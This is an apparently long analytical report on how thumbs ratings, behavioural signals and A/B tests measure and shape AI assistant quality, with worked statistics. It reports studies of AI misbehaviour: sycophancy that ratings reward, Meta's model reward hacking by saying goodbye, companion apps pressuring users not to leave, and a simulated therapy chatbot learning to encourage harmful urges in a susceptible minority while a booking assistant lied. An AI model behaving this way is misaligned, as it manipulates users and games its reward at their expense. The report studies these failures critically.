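Anthropic's study uses ratings that users chose to give. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with three kinds of "disempowerment potential". Reality distortion potential means the assistant may lead the user to believe something false, for instance by confirming that her neighbours are spying on her. Value judgment distortion potential means the user leaves moral judgments to the assistant, and action distortion potential means she hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to an ex-partner. A Claude model graded each conversation for each kind on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a validation test, more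 than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on such a short scale.

The researchers then compared the share of thumbs-ups in conversations graded moderate or severe with the share in all rated conversations, which was about 80%. The share was higher for all three kinds, although with a baseline that high, the gap can't be more than about 20 points. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it isn't just due to people rating personal conversations more kindly than coding sessions.

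Such conversations are uncommon. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* examined a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from December 2025 and found severe reality distortion potential, the most common severe kind, in about 1 in 1,300. Mild cases of each kind appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

Approval fell well below the baseline when the conversation contained signs that the user had adopted the assistant's value judgments or acted on its advice. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above the baseline when users had come to believe something false, even when they seemed to have acted on it.

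The fall for actions is partly built into the method, because an expression of regret is one of the signs that the researchers used to identify these cases. People who say they regret something will naturally tend to rate it badly. The exception for false beliefs is more informative. A man who sends a cruel message may get an angry reply within the hour, whereas a man who now believes in a plot against him has no reason to think the answer was wrong. Ratings can correct themselves only if the user finds out about the mistake. (Whether people rate answers differently after more time has passed is a question for a later section.)

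This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. The moderate grade also covers some exchanges that a user may be right to value. For example, regularly asking what to do about a difficult boss might be graded as moderate action distortion potential, even if the advice is good each time. And the raters chose themselves, as always with thumbs data. The study by Cheng and colleagues was randomized, while Anthropic's used real ratings from a commercial product. Since the two studies have different weaknesses and agree on the direction, thumbs ratings probably reward agreement to some extent, at least on personal questions.

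### Where ratings track quality

OpenAI's view that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong also has some support. In the paper-review app, users gave 283 comments a negative vote. An AI judge attributed 71% of these votes to likely false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable requests for detail, and another 6% to errors in reading the uploaded file. The judge was asked to explain each negative vote, which may have biased it toward finding fault, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* gives no comparable figure for comments without votes. Still, the users were probably researchers, and many would have known the paper well enough to tell whether a criticism was fair.

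The same users gave 407 positive votes to a product whose only purpose is to criticise, so people evidently don't always punish disagreement. They may accept it more readily when they have asked for it and can check it. Someone who wants to hear that a quarrel wasn't her fault is rarely in that position.

Users also notice faults that automated graders miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took complaints that people had typed during real conversations and asked two models to revise the faulty answers with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model resolved the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it, and the smaller model in 26% and 53%. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint had worked, and asked a strong AI judge to choose between the two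 revisions. The judge chose the successful one only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

The figures for real conversations are rough, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automated check on whether a revision had dealt with the complaint. The researchers also planted errors in good answers, so that they knew what the correction should be. Feedback raised the smaller model's success rate on these answers from 43% to 78%. But the feedback came from a model that had been told the error, so the result shows how much correct complaints help without showing how often users' complaints are correct.

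A typed complaint also contains much more information than a thumbs-down. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used another model to separate complaints that would apply to anyone who asked the same question from those that reflected one person's wishes, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan. Only 48% would apply to anyone. A thumbs-down on the pasta recipe would look the same as one on a recipe with a dangerous cooking time.

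Negative ratings are probably better evidence than positive ones. A user who presses thumbs-down has usually noticed something she didn't want, often a real fault. A thumbs-up means that the user noticed no serious fault, which is weak evidence that there was none if she couldn't check.

### What side-by-side choices add

Asking a user to choose between two answers to the same prompt removes several sources of noise. Users differ in how freely they give thumbs-ups, but even someone who almost never gives one can say which of two answers she prefers. Her mood, the topic and the difficulty of the question are the same for both answers. The choice is informative even when both answers, or neither, would have earned a thumbs-up. Showing pairs to a random sample of users can also reach people who would never look for a rating button, although they may skip the question or click on anything to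 get back to work.

Developers often turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score s and sets the probability that a user prefers answer A to answer B at:

P(A over B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that users choose either one is 50%. The score combines everything that influenced the choice and doesn't measure truth separately. Suppose a flattering answer gains 0.6 because users like agreement and loses 0.4 because it is less accurate. Its net advantage is 0.2, so users choose it 55% of the time. If users notice only half of the difference in accuracy, the advantage grows to 0.4 and they choose the flattering answer 60% of the time.

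Seeing a second answer can help users notice an inaccuracy, since a reader who sees two different dates for the same event knows that at least one is wrong. On a personal question it may have the opposite effect, because the user sees an answer that takes her side next to one that doesn't. As with a thumbs-up, she chooses before she has acted on the advice. Her choice is also only relative, so she may prefer one answer even when both are bad.

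## What does user behaviour reveal about the quality of an answer?

Few users rate an answer, but nearly all of them do something after reading it, such as copying it, asking again, closing the window or coming back the next day. A company can log these implicit signals for every conversation without interrupting anyone, which avoids the small, self-selected samples that thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons produce. The signals can be hard to interpret, though, because the same action can follow a good answer or a bad one.

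### Seven signals and how to read them

| What the user does | Why she might do it after a good answer | Why she might do it after a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the answer | She pastes a finished email and sends it | She pastes code that then fails to run |
| Regenerates it | She liked the first poem and wants another to choose from | The first attempt missed the point |
| Rephrases the request | The answer helped her see what she really wanted to ask | The model misunderstood her |
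| Asks a follow-up question | The explanation made her curious | The explanation left out something she needed |
| Has a long conversation | She works through a whole topic, as with a tutor | She spends an hour correcting the same mistake |
| Leaves without another message | She has what she came for | She has given up |
| Returns the next day | She has a new task and expects good help | Yesterday's advice didn't work, or she opens the app out of habit |

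What a user does next sometimes shows whether an answer worked. If a user copies some code and returns ten minutes later with an error message, the code probably failed. But the company sees only what happens inside its own product. It doesn't know whether an email the assistant drafted got a reply, and the maker of a coding assistant may not know whether a developer later deleted the code she accepted.

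A user's silence is especially hard to interpret because most conversations end without a goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of chatbot conversations for 60 ways of saying goodbye. They found a goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in each of the two sets from AI companions. Someone asking for a spreadsheet formula is probably even less likely to say goodbye.

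### The Bing bug

The standard warning about behavioural metrics comes from web search. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Microsoft's Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people searched again when the first results didn't help. Revenue per user rose by more than 30% because people clicked more ads, which were now more useful relative to the results. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a large improvement on the closest available metrics.

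To find a better metric, the researchers split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so users per month can't be used to compare versions. A better version should usually lower queries per session, since people want their answer quickly, but this number can also fall because people give up. A better version should also raise sessions per user, since satisfied people are expected to come back more often. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of the criterion it used to judge experiments.

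A company that tracks sessions can spot a problem earlier than one that tracks only total queries. Suppose people normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, for a total of 20 queries. A bug raises queries per session to 2.3 and puts some people off, so sessions fall to 9.6. Total queries rise 10%, to about 22, although people are visiting less. If sessions later fall to 8.5 as more people switch to a rival, the total drops to 19.6, below its level before the bug.

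In another Bing experiment, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, users gradually came back less often after Bing deliberately made its results worse. This supports the assumption that satisfied people search more often, which the bug alone doesn't prove.

### How far the reasoning carries over to chatbots

Microsoft's distrust of query counts applies to chatbots too. A model that misunderstands people will get more messages from them, because they have to correct it. A company that chose the version with the most messages per user could therefore choose the worse one. Choosing the version with the fewest messages isn't safe either, since a student may learn more from a long exchange than a short one.

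The case for sessions per user is weaker for a chatbot than for a search engine. People mostly use a search engine for needs that arise elsewhere, such as finding a plumber. Better search results don't create more of these needs, so extra sessions suggest that people are bringing Bing tasks they would otherwise have taken to a rival or not looked up. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they had no good way to identify tasks. But a chatbot can itself give people a reason to visit, such as company or praise. A rule that favoured more frequent visits would probably have selected HH, the flattering ChatGPT version that drew people back more often.

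Failed advice can also add sessions. If a user tries a faulty recipe and comes back an hour later to ask what went wrong, the two visits count as two sessions under the 30-minute rule, even though the task failed. A correct recipe would have led to only one session. Search engines can gain sessions this way too, but chatbots give more advice that takes time to try out.

An assistant that remembers months of conversations is also harder to leave than a search engine, so people may keep returning to it for a while after a rival has become better.

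### Inferring satisfaction from the next message

A company can use a model to classify users' messages instead of counting them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, used GPT-5 to look for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the message a user sent after receiving an answer. GPT-5 labelled each exchange Good, Bad or Unknown. In a sample of about 1.1 million conversations, Good exchanges were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

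The researchers checked the labels against human judgments of 149 public chatbot messages. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The model's kappa with the most common human label was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.27. If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.14 means 57% agreement. The model did not do much worse than the people checking it, whose average kappa with each other was 0.20. They didn't see the assistant's answers, which may have made the task harder. The model's kappa was 0.83 for whether a message was about work.

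Chatterji and colleagues then compared the labels with thumbs ratings on roughly 60,000 answers, 86% of which had a thumbs-up. After a thumbs-up, the user's next message was 9.5 times as likely to be labelled Good as Bad. After a thumbs-down, the two labels were about equally likely.

These figures imply that most Bad labels follow an answer the user liked. If Unknown labels are left out, 1,000 rated answers would include 860 with a thumbs-up, of which about 778 get a Good label and 82 a Bad one. The 140 with a thumbs-down split into 70 and 70. So 82 of the 152 Bad labels, or 54%, follow a thumbs-up. Unknown labels were divided about evenly between the two ratings, and counting them would raise that share. A Bad label is still somewhat informative, because thumbs-downs make up nearly half of the answers with that label but only 14% of all rated answers. The labels could help a company compare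 averages across many conversations, but they are too unreliable for identifying individual bad answers.

The average share of Good labels can also change because people ask for different things. Between July 2024 and June 2025, requests for ChatGPT to carry out a task fell from about 46% of messages to 35%, while requests for information or advice rose from about 46% to 52%. Requests for information or advice get better labels, so the share of Good labels could have risen somewhat even if the answers had stayed the same. Labels differ even more by topic. Good labels outnumbered Bad ones by more than seven to one when people talked about themselves and their feelings, but by only 2.7 to one for technical help. This doesn't show that ChatGPT is better at comforting people than at fixing software, because users soon find out when a fix has failed but may never find out that reassurance was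 misplaced.

The method also can't score an answer that gets no reply, so it misses the last answer in every conversation. That answer may have solved the user's problem or made them give up.

### Complaints and praise in conversation

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled 109 conversations from two public collections for more specific kinds of feedback: praise, rephrased requests, corrections and requests for clarification. More than half of users' later messages in longer conversations contained feedback. Negative feedback was common and praise rare, whereas OpenAI found far more satisfaction than dissatisfaction.

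Both the users and the definitions were different. Liu and colleagues treat a request to label the y-axis of a chart as a sign that the chart fell short, but someone who is pleased with the chart and wants to finish it could make the same request. If a company counts every such request as a complaint, a model that people use for complicated work will look worse than one they use for trivia.

Two of the researchers agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (kappa 0.70). But when GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. That model is small and old, so a current one would probably do better.

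Praise can be misleading even when a model detects it correctly. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read some of these requests and found that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper ones. In one of the collections, some users praised the model to encourage it to do something harmful. A company that treated all praise as a success would reward these answers too.

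Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from this feedback. Liu and colleagues used the content of complaints to produce better training examples, which improved results on a test of short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such results understate the value of complaints because AI judges often overlook the corrections that complaints lead to. Liu and colleagues' results partly support this argument. They had a stronger model write one answer using the complaint and another from scratch, and an automated scorer compared the two. The answer written with the complaint won 19% of the time when the scorer couldn't see the complaint and 48% when it could. Showing the scorer the complaint made a large difference, but even in this fairer comparison, using the complaint had no clear advantage over starting again.

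### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

A product can also lengthen a conversation without improving it. De Freitas and colleagues tested six companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. In 200 conversations per app, a model playing the user exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this. The audit can't show whether the companies designed these replies or the models learned the behaviour in training.

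The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,161 people. Each person chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, received a randomly assigned reply, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. After a friendly farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they sent an average of 3.60 messages and stayed 98 seconds. Four other kinds of pressure, including guilt and pretending to grab the user's arm, also increased both numbers.

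The extra messages people sent after being pressured to stay were associated with curiosity and anger, not with expected enjoyment. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after this pressure, about three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. Most of these conversations would presumably have counted as engaging under Meta's test, which is whether a user continues within ten minutes.

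The most effective of these tricks, the promise of one more thing, was also one that people didn't seem to resent. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The average was 74 for the grabbed arm, 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for the promise of one more thing. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. These people were reacting to an imagined app, though, and the participants in the live chats said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Neither experiment measured whether people came back the next day.

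### Does coming back prove that an assistant is useful?

OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. People don't have to use it and can switch to a rival, so a steady loss of users would be strong evidence that something was wrong.

A rise in return visits is harder to interpret, because people also come back out of habit, loneliness or a liking for praise. In the research by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. This counts against the view that more use means more benefit, but it doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, and they might have felt even worse without it. The platform experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues similarly note that highly active users differ from others in other ways, such as how much free time they have.

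People can also depend on an assistant that is useful to them. A programmer may feel lost without an assistant because it saves her hours every day. Her visits don't measure what matters, which is whether she would be worse off without it.

A company or university could test whether people use an AI assistant because it helps them, out of habit, or because of a harmful dependence by paying a random group of users to go without any AI assistant for two months. If the assistant had been useful, these people should do worse at the tasks they used it for. If they used it mostly out of habit, they should do about as well, and many should use it less after the two months. If they were dependent in a harmful way, they might feel worse for the first week or two and then better than the people who kept using it. A break of only a few days would therefore be misleading. Measuring how quickly people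 returned would be misleading too, since they might rush back to either a useful tool or a harmful one.

An AI company could also test this more directly with its existing tools, by giving one group more accurate answers in the same tone as before and another group equally accurate answers without the unearned praise. If return visits rose with accuracy and barely changed without the praise, they would be a reasonable guide to usefulness. If visits fell sharply without the praise, the company couldn't treat a rise in visits as a sign that its answers had improved.

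Such a test would need to run longer than usual. Sigerson and colleagues report that when a social media platform changes how it ranks content, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If chatbot habits form or fade at a similar pace, a one-week test would miss most of the effect.

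## How strongly can ratings and launch tests shape a model?

A company can use people's reactions to choose among finished models or to train one. Either use can make a model less helpful if the metric is a poor measure of what helps people, but the two differ in how far and how fast they can change the model.

### Choosing the best of five

Suppose a company tests five candidate models on live users, and their scores on the launch metric follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). On average, the best of five such scores is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. What the company ultimately cares about is users' real benefit, such as the time an assistant saves them. Let r be the correlation between the measured score and that benefit across candidates. If the company launches the top scorer, then:

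expected benefit gained = 1.16 × r standard deviations of benefit

Users gain 0.58 standard deviations if r = 0.5 and lose 0.23 if r = −0.2, although the company's dashboard shows the same improvement in both cases. If the candidates typically differ by two minutes saved per week, users gain about 1.2 minutes a week in the first case and lose about half a minute in the second.

One launch therefore has little effect, but the effects add up if engineers build each new set of candidates from the last winner. After ten launches, users would be 5.8 standard deviations better off if r = 0.5 and 2.3 worse off if r = −0.2. Testing more candidates at once has much less effect, because the best of ten is only 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a hundred is only 2.51 above it.

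This calculation assumes that the score and the benefit have a joint normal distribution, that candidates vary equally in every round, and that r stays the same. The last assumption is the least likely to hold. Early launches may fix obvious faults, which both pleases and helps users. Once those faults are gone, the remaining candidates may differ mostly in how appealing they are, and r could fall or turn negative. A company can't check whether r has changed without measuring the benefit itself.

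### Is one bit per test too little to matter?

A decision to launch or reject a model conveys at most one bit of information, as much as a coin toss. Choosing among five candidates conveys at most 2.3 bits. Training uses far more information than these decisions, which on their own might hardly shape a model with billions of parameters. Meta's predictor of heart reactions learned from a million labelled answers, a tenth of which had hearts, and those labels could contain up to about 470,000 bits.

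A few launch decisions carry too little information to specify a personality in detail, but that doesn't limit how far they can move a model along a single trait, such as agreeableness. If a candidate is equally likely to be better or worse than the current model on the metric, launching it only when it is better gains an average of 0.40 standard deviations per test, or eight over twenty tests. A single launch decision gave the flattering version of GPT-4o to about 500 million people.

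*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example of repeated selection, in which only the system prompt of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, was changed. In each of eight rounds, AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed changes, which clinical experts reviewed. Slingshot then tested one to three candidates against the current prompt on live users for about 48 hours. It adopted the candidate with the highest next-day retention, provided it beat the current prompt and passed checks for safety and sycophancy. There were 19 candidates in all, so the eight decisions conveyed at most 14 bits of information.

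Multiplying the winners' measured gains gives a 29.4% rise in retention. That figure is too high because of the winner's curse: the candidate with the best result has usually had some good luck as well. Zhu and colleagues corrected each result by pulling it toward the average of all candidates:

adjusted gain = m + b × (measured gain − m), where b = t² / (t² + s²)

Here m is the average candidate's gain (1.02%), t is the standard deviation of the true gains (1.88%), and s is the standard error of the result. The first winner had a measured gain of 5.91%, but its standard error was 5.00%, so b is only 0.12 and the adjusted gain is 1.63%. Only two of the eight rounds produced a convincing result on their own. The adjusted total over all eight is 13.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.4% to 22.7%.

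So a few noisy tests can accompany a substantial change in behaviour, but they account for only part of it. The average candidate raised retention by an estimated 1.02%, so adopting a random one in every round would have raised it by about 8.5%. Choosing candidates by test result added roughly another five points. This split is uncertain because the average comes from only 19 noisy results, but the agents that proposed the changes probably contributed at least as much as the tests used to choose among them.

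Noise also limits the harm from selecting on a bad metric. In Ash's tests, the typical standard error was 3.05%, larger than the true differences between candidates, so the measured effect on retention correlated at only about 0.5 with the true effect. If the true effect had a correlation of −0.2 with users' benefit, the measured effect would have a correlation of only about −0.1 with it. A company with hundreds of millions of users can run more precise tests, which makes selection stronger whether the metric is good or bad.

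For Ash, retention and honesty did not always conflict. One of the two convincing gains in retention, a measured rise of 5.1%, came from a change called "Honest over agreeable". But nobody knows whether the eight rounds improved users' mental health. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such outcomes take too long to measure for each change.

### Choosing among replies at Chai

A company can also apply selection to every reply instead of every launch. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes doing this on the app of Chai Research, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, a separate reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. The best of four normally distributed scores averages 1.03 standard deviations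 above the mean, so the selection on each reply was nearly as strong as in a single five-way launch test. The effect didn't accumulate, because the chatbot itself never changed.

The researchers trained reward models on past conversations to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, accept a reply without asking for another, or do both. They then ran a 30-day test on new users. The table shows the changes relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

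| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. If Chai had chosen among the three by conversation length, it would have picked the worst one for its commercial goal of keeping users. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, and the paper seems unfinished, with an "X" in place of some results. The experiment also didn't measure whether people were better off for using the app more.

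Star ratings were less useful as a target. Users gave the top rating of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. Predicting four stars made no clear difference to conversation length (+1.2%, ±2.5 points), while predicting at least three stars raised it by 9.8%. Avoiding replies people disliked seems to have mattered more than finding ones they loved, which fits the earlier evidence that negative ratings are more informative than positive ones.

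### Training for hearts at Meta

In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, the reward changed the model itself. The heart predictor scored the latest answer based on up to ten turns of conversation. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. But Han and colleagues found that it distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers and sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

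They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention. Users whose share of answers with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-ups was linked to 5% higher odds. The analysis controlled for factors such as how many prompts each user sent, but it can't show that earning more hearts makes people return, because people who already like the assistant may both give more hearts and return more often.

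During training, the model generated four answers to each prompt, and the update made the highest-scoring answer more likely. A penalty limited how far the model could drift from its starting point. Unlike at Chai, each update changed the model that generated the next four answers, so small preferences could build up over about 10,000 steps.

| Weight of heart reward | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Answers containing "bye" |
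|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell as hearts increased, by what Han and colleagues describe as 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness score comes from another reward model and its scale has no natural zero. The decline itself is clear, and a launch test that counted only hearts would have missed it.

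Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where they had also been most common in the training data. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. So the 28% rise is mostly evidence of a more appealing personality, not of better help with practical tasks such as filling in a tax form.

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, which means raising a score in ways that don't serve its purpose. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. The version with a weight of 0.3 said it repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

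Han and colleagues saw reward hacking only in the version with the higher weight. But in one of their examples from the lower-weight version, the model responds to a greeting by telling the user that it was nice chatting, so lowering the weight reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

How a model hacks its reward depends on what is rewarded. A model trained for hearts ended conversations too early, whereas one trained to keep people talking might try to stop them from leaving. Tracking conversation length could therefore expose a hack that earns hearts, and vice versa. Han and colleagues suspected that the goodbyes might affect long-term engagement, but they published no retention results for the three versions.

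Nie and colleagues, who worked on AI characters at Meta, later found similar problems with thumbs-ups. Users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They also gave them to final answers rather than clarifying questions, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups scored long answers above questions about what the user meant. The predictors could even base their scores on the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play, instead of the quality of the reply. The team concluded that these predictors were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

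### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Researchers have studied more dangerous behaviour only in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as wanting to take drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority approved of encouragement to act on their urges. Even when only 2% of users were in this minority, the model learned to encourage them and give everyone else appropriate advice.

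The model could tell the two groups apart from descriptions of the users' personalities, even when the descriptions didn't explicitly mention gullibility. Real assistants may have similar cues, especially if they remember earlier conversations.

Averages can hide such behaviour. If encouragement raised approval from 50% to 90% among 2% of users, overall approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points, and a launch test would show a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the behaviour. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

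The researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful advice, so the simulation can't show how common this is in practice. It shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such a minority if one exists and is recognisable. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues found that real people prefer advice that takes their side, but that is very different from approving of encouragement to use drugs.

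A model could also get better ratings by changing what people ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model might suggest easier follow-up tasks or discourage people from attempting difficult ones. For example, if users approve of 90% of answers to easy questions and 60% of answers to hard ones, overall approval is 75% when half the questions are easy. If the model steers people until 70% of questions are easy, approval rises to 81%, although no answer has improved. Randomly assigning users to models doesn't prevent this, because the model changes what users ask after the test begins. The company would also need to run both models on the same fixed set of questions.

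### Which safeguards worked

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to the training of their simulated therapy chatbot. This reduced the harm only a little, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's results on standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings, but it backfired with a booking assistant that had learned to lie when its booking tool failed. With the filter, the assistant stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking instead.

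After version 12, Meta's character team capped reward-model scores, and engagement among live users recovered. The cap may have helped, but Meta also changed its annotation guidelines and training data over the same period, and those changes may explain some of the recovery. Higher engagement also doesn't prove that users were better off.

In one of Meta's experiments, researchers removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so that using them couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The team had to clean up the training prompts too.

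Ash's rule against sycophancy produced the clearest result from live use. In the fourth round, a candidate prompt designed to shorten answers had an acceptable effect on retention, but 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the current prompt, so the rule barred it. Across all eight rounds, the prompts Slingshot adopted had rates between about 1.6% and 2.7%. The rule worked because it was based on the messages themselves and could block a prompt regardless of its effect on retention. But it used an average over all messages, so Slingshot would need to score conversations with its most vulnerable users separately to catch the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

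## Why do experiments favour metrics that move fast?

A company can act on an effect only if it can distinguish it from chance. Statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size, is much higher for some metrics than for others. A test may show within days that people send more messages, yet fail to show a small decline in the quality of their decisions even with a million users. A company that launches whatever produces a significant gain will therefore tend to improve what it can measure quickly, even if nobody chose that as the goal.

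### How many users a test needs

The number of users an experiment needs depends on how much the outcome varies among users (its standard deviation, σ) and on the size of the effect the company wants to detect (δ). With n users in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two means is σ × √(2/n).

By the usual 5% standard, a result is significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all tests would miss it through bad luck. To raise the power to 80%, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The total is 2.8 standard errors:

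δ = 2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives 15.7 × σ²/δ², which rounds to a simple rule for the number of users per group:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Because δ is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users.

Suppose half of an assistant's users return in a given week, and the company wants to detect a rise from 50% to 50.5%. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, σ² is p × (1 − p), which here is 0.25. The company needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.005², or 160,000 users per group.

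Suppose the company also wants to know whether the assistant's advice turned out well, so it surveys people three months later and hopes to detect a shift of 0.02 standard deviations. That takes 16 / 0.02², or 40,000 replies per group. If 2% of people reply, the company has to survey 2 million users per group.

A half-point change in the return rate is only 0.01 standard deviations. The survey effect is twice as large, so the survey needs a quarter as many observations. But it needs 12.5 times as many users, because the company can log everyone's return visits, while very few people answer the survey about their decisions.

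### Why a longer test may not be more precise

A test that runs longer usually includes more users, so its results should become more precise. This works for many metrics, but Kohavi and colleagues found that it failed for sessions per user, the metric at the centre of Bing's test criterion. The confidence interval for the percentage change in that metric hardly narrowed with time. Its width is roughly proportional to:

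(standard deviation / mean) / √n

Over 31 days the number of users grew, but the standard deviation grew faster than the mean. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so the width of the interval changed by less than 10%.

For example, if a test grows from 100,000 to 200,000 users, the confidence interval should shrink by 29%. But if the metric's ratio of standard deviation to mean rises from 1.5 to 2.1 over the same period, the interval stays almost as wide as before. One likely reason is that regular users accumulate sessions every week, while occasional users who first appear in week three have had time for only one or two.

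To measure sessions per user more precisely, a company has to put more users into the test each day. That is hard for a small company, and even on large platforms experiments compete for users, according to Sigerson and colleagues.

### What past behaviour can and cannot fix

Companies can also make a test more precise by reducing noise. The standard method is CUPED (Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data), which Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, developed at Microsoft. People who used a product heavily last month will probably use it heavily this month whichever version they get. CUPED subtracts the part of each user's outcome that earlier behaviour predicts:

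adjusted outcome = Y − θ × (X − average X)

Y is the outcome during the test, X is usually the same metric before the test, and θ is the change in Y that typically goes with a one-unit change in X. Suppose the group with the new model happened to average 3.02 visits a week before the test, and the other group 3.00. During the test they average 3.05 and 3.00. The raw difference is 0.05 visits, but the groups already differed by 0.02 before the test. If θ is 0.8, the adjusted difference is 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.034.

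The adjustment doesn't bias the result, because the new model can't have changed what people did before they got it. If the correlation between X and Y is ρ, the adjustment leaves 1 − ρ² of the variance. A correlation of 0.7 therefore roughly halves both the variance and the number of users the test needs. Bing achieved about that reduction. In the return-rate example, the company would need about 80,000 users per group instead of 160,000.

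In *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) report that Netflix, Microsoft and Meta use CUPED, but that some versions can make estimates less precise. One common version, which they attribute to platforms including Statsig, uses a single adjustment coefficient, θ, calculated from all users. At ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, this version more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments, a loss of precision equivalent to losing almost nine tenths of the users. Calculating θ separately for each group avoids the problem.

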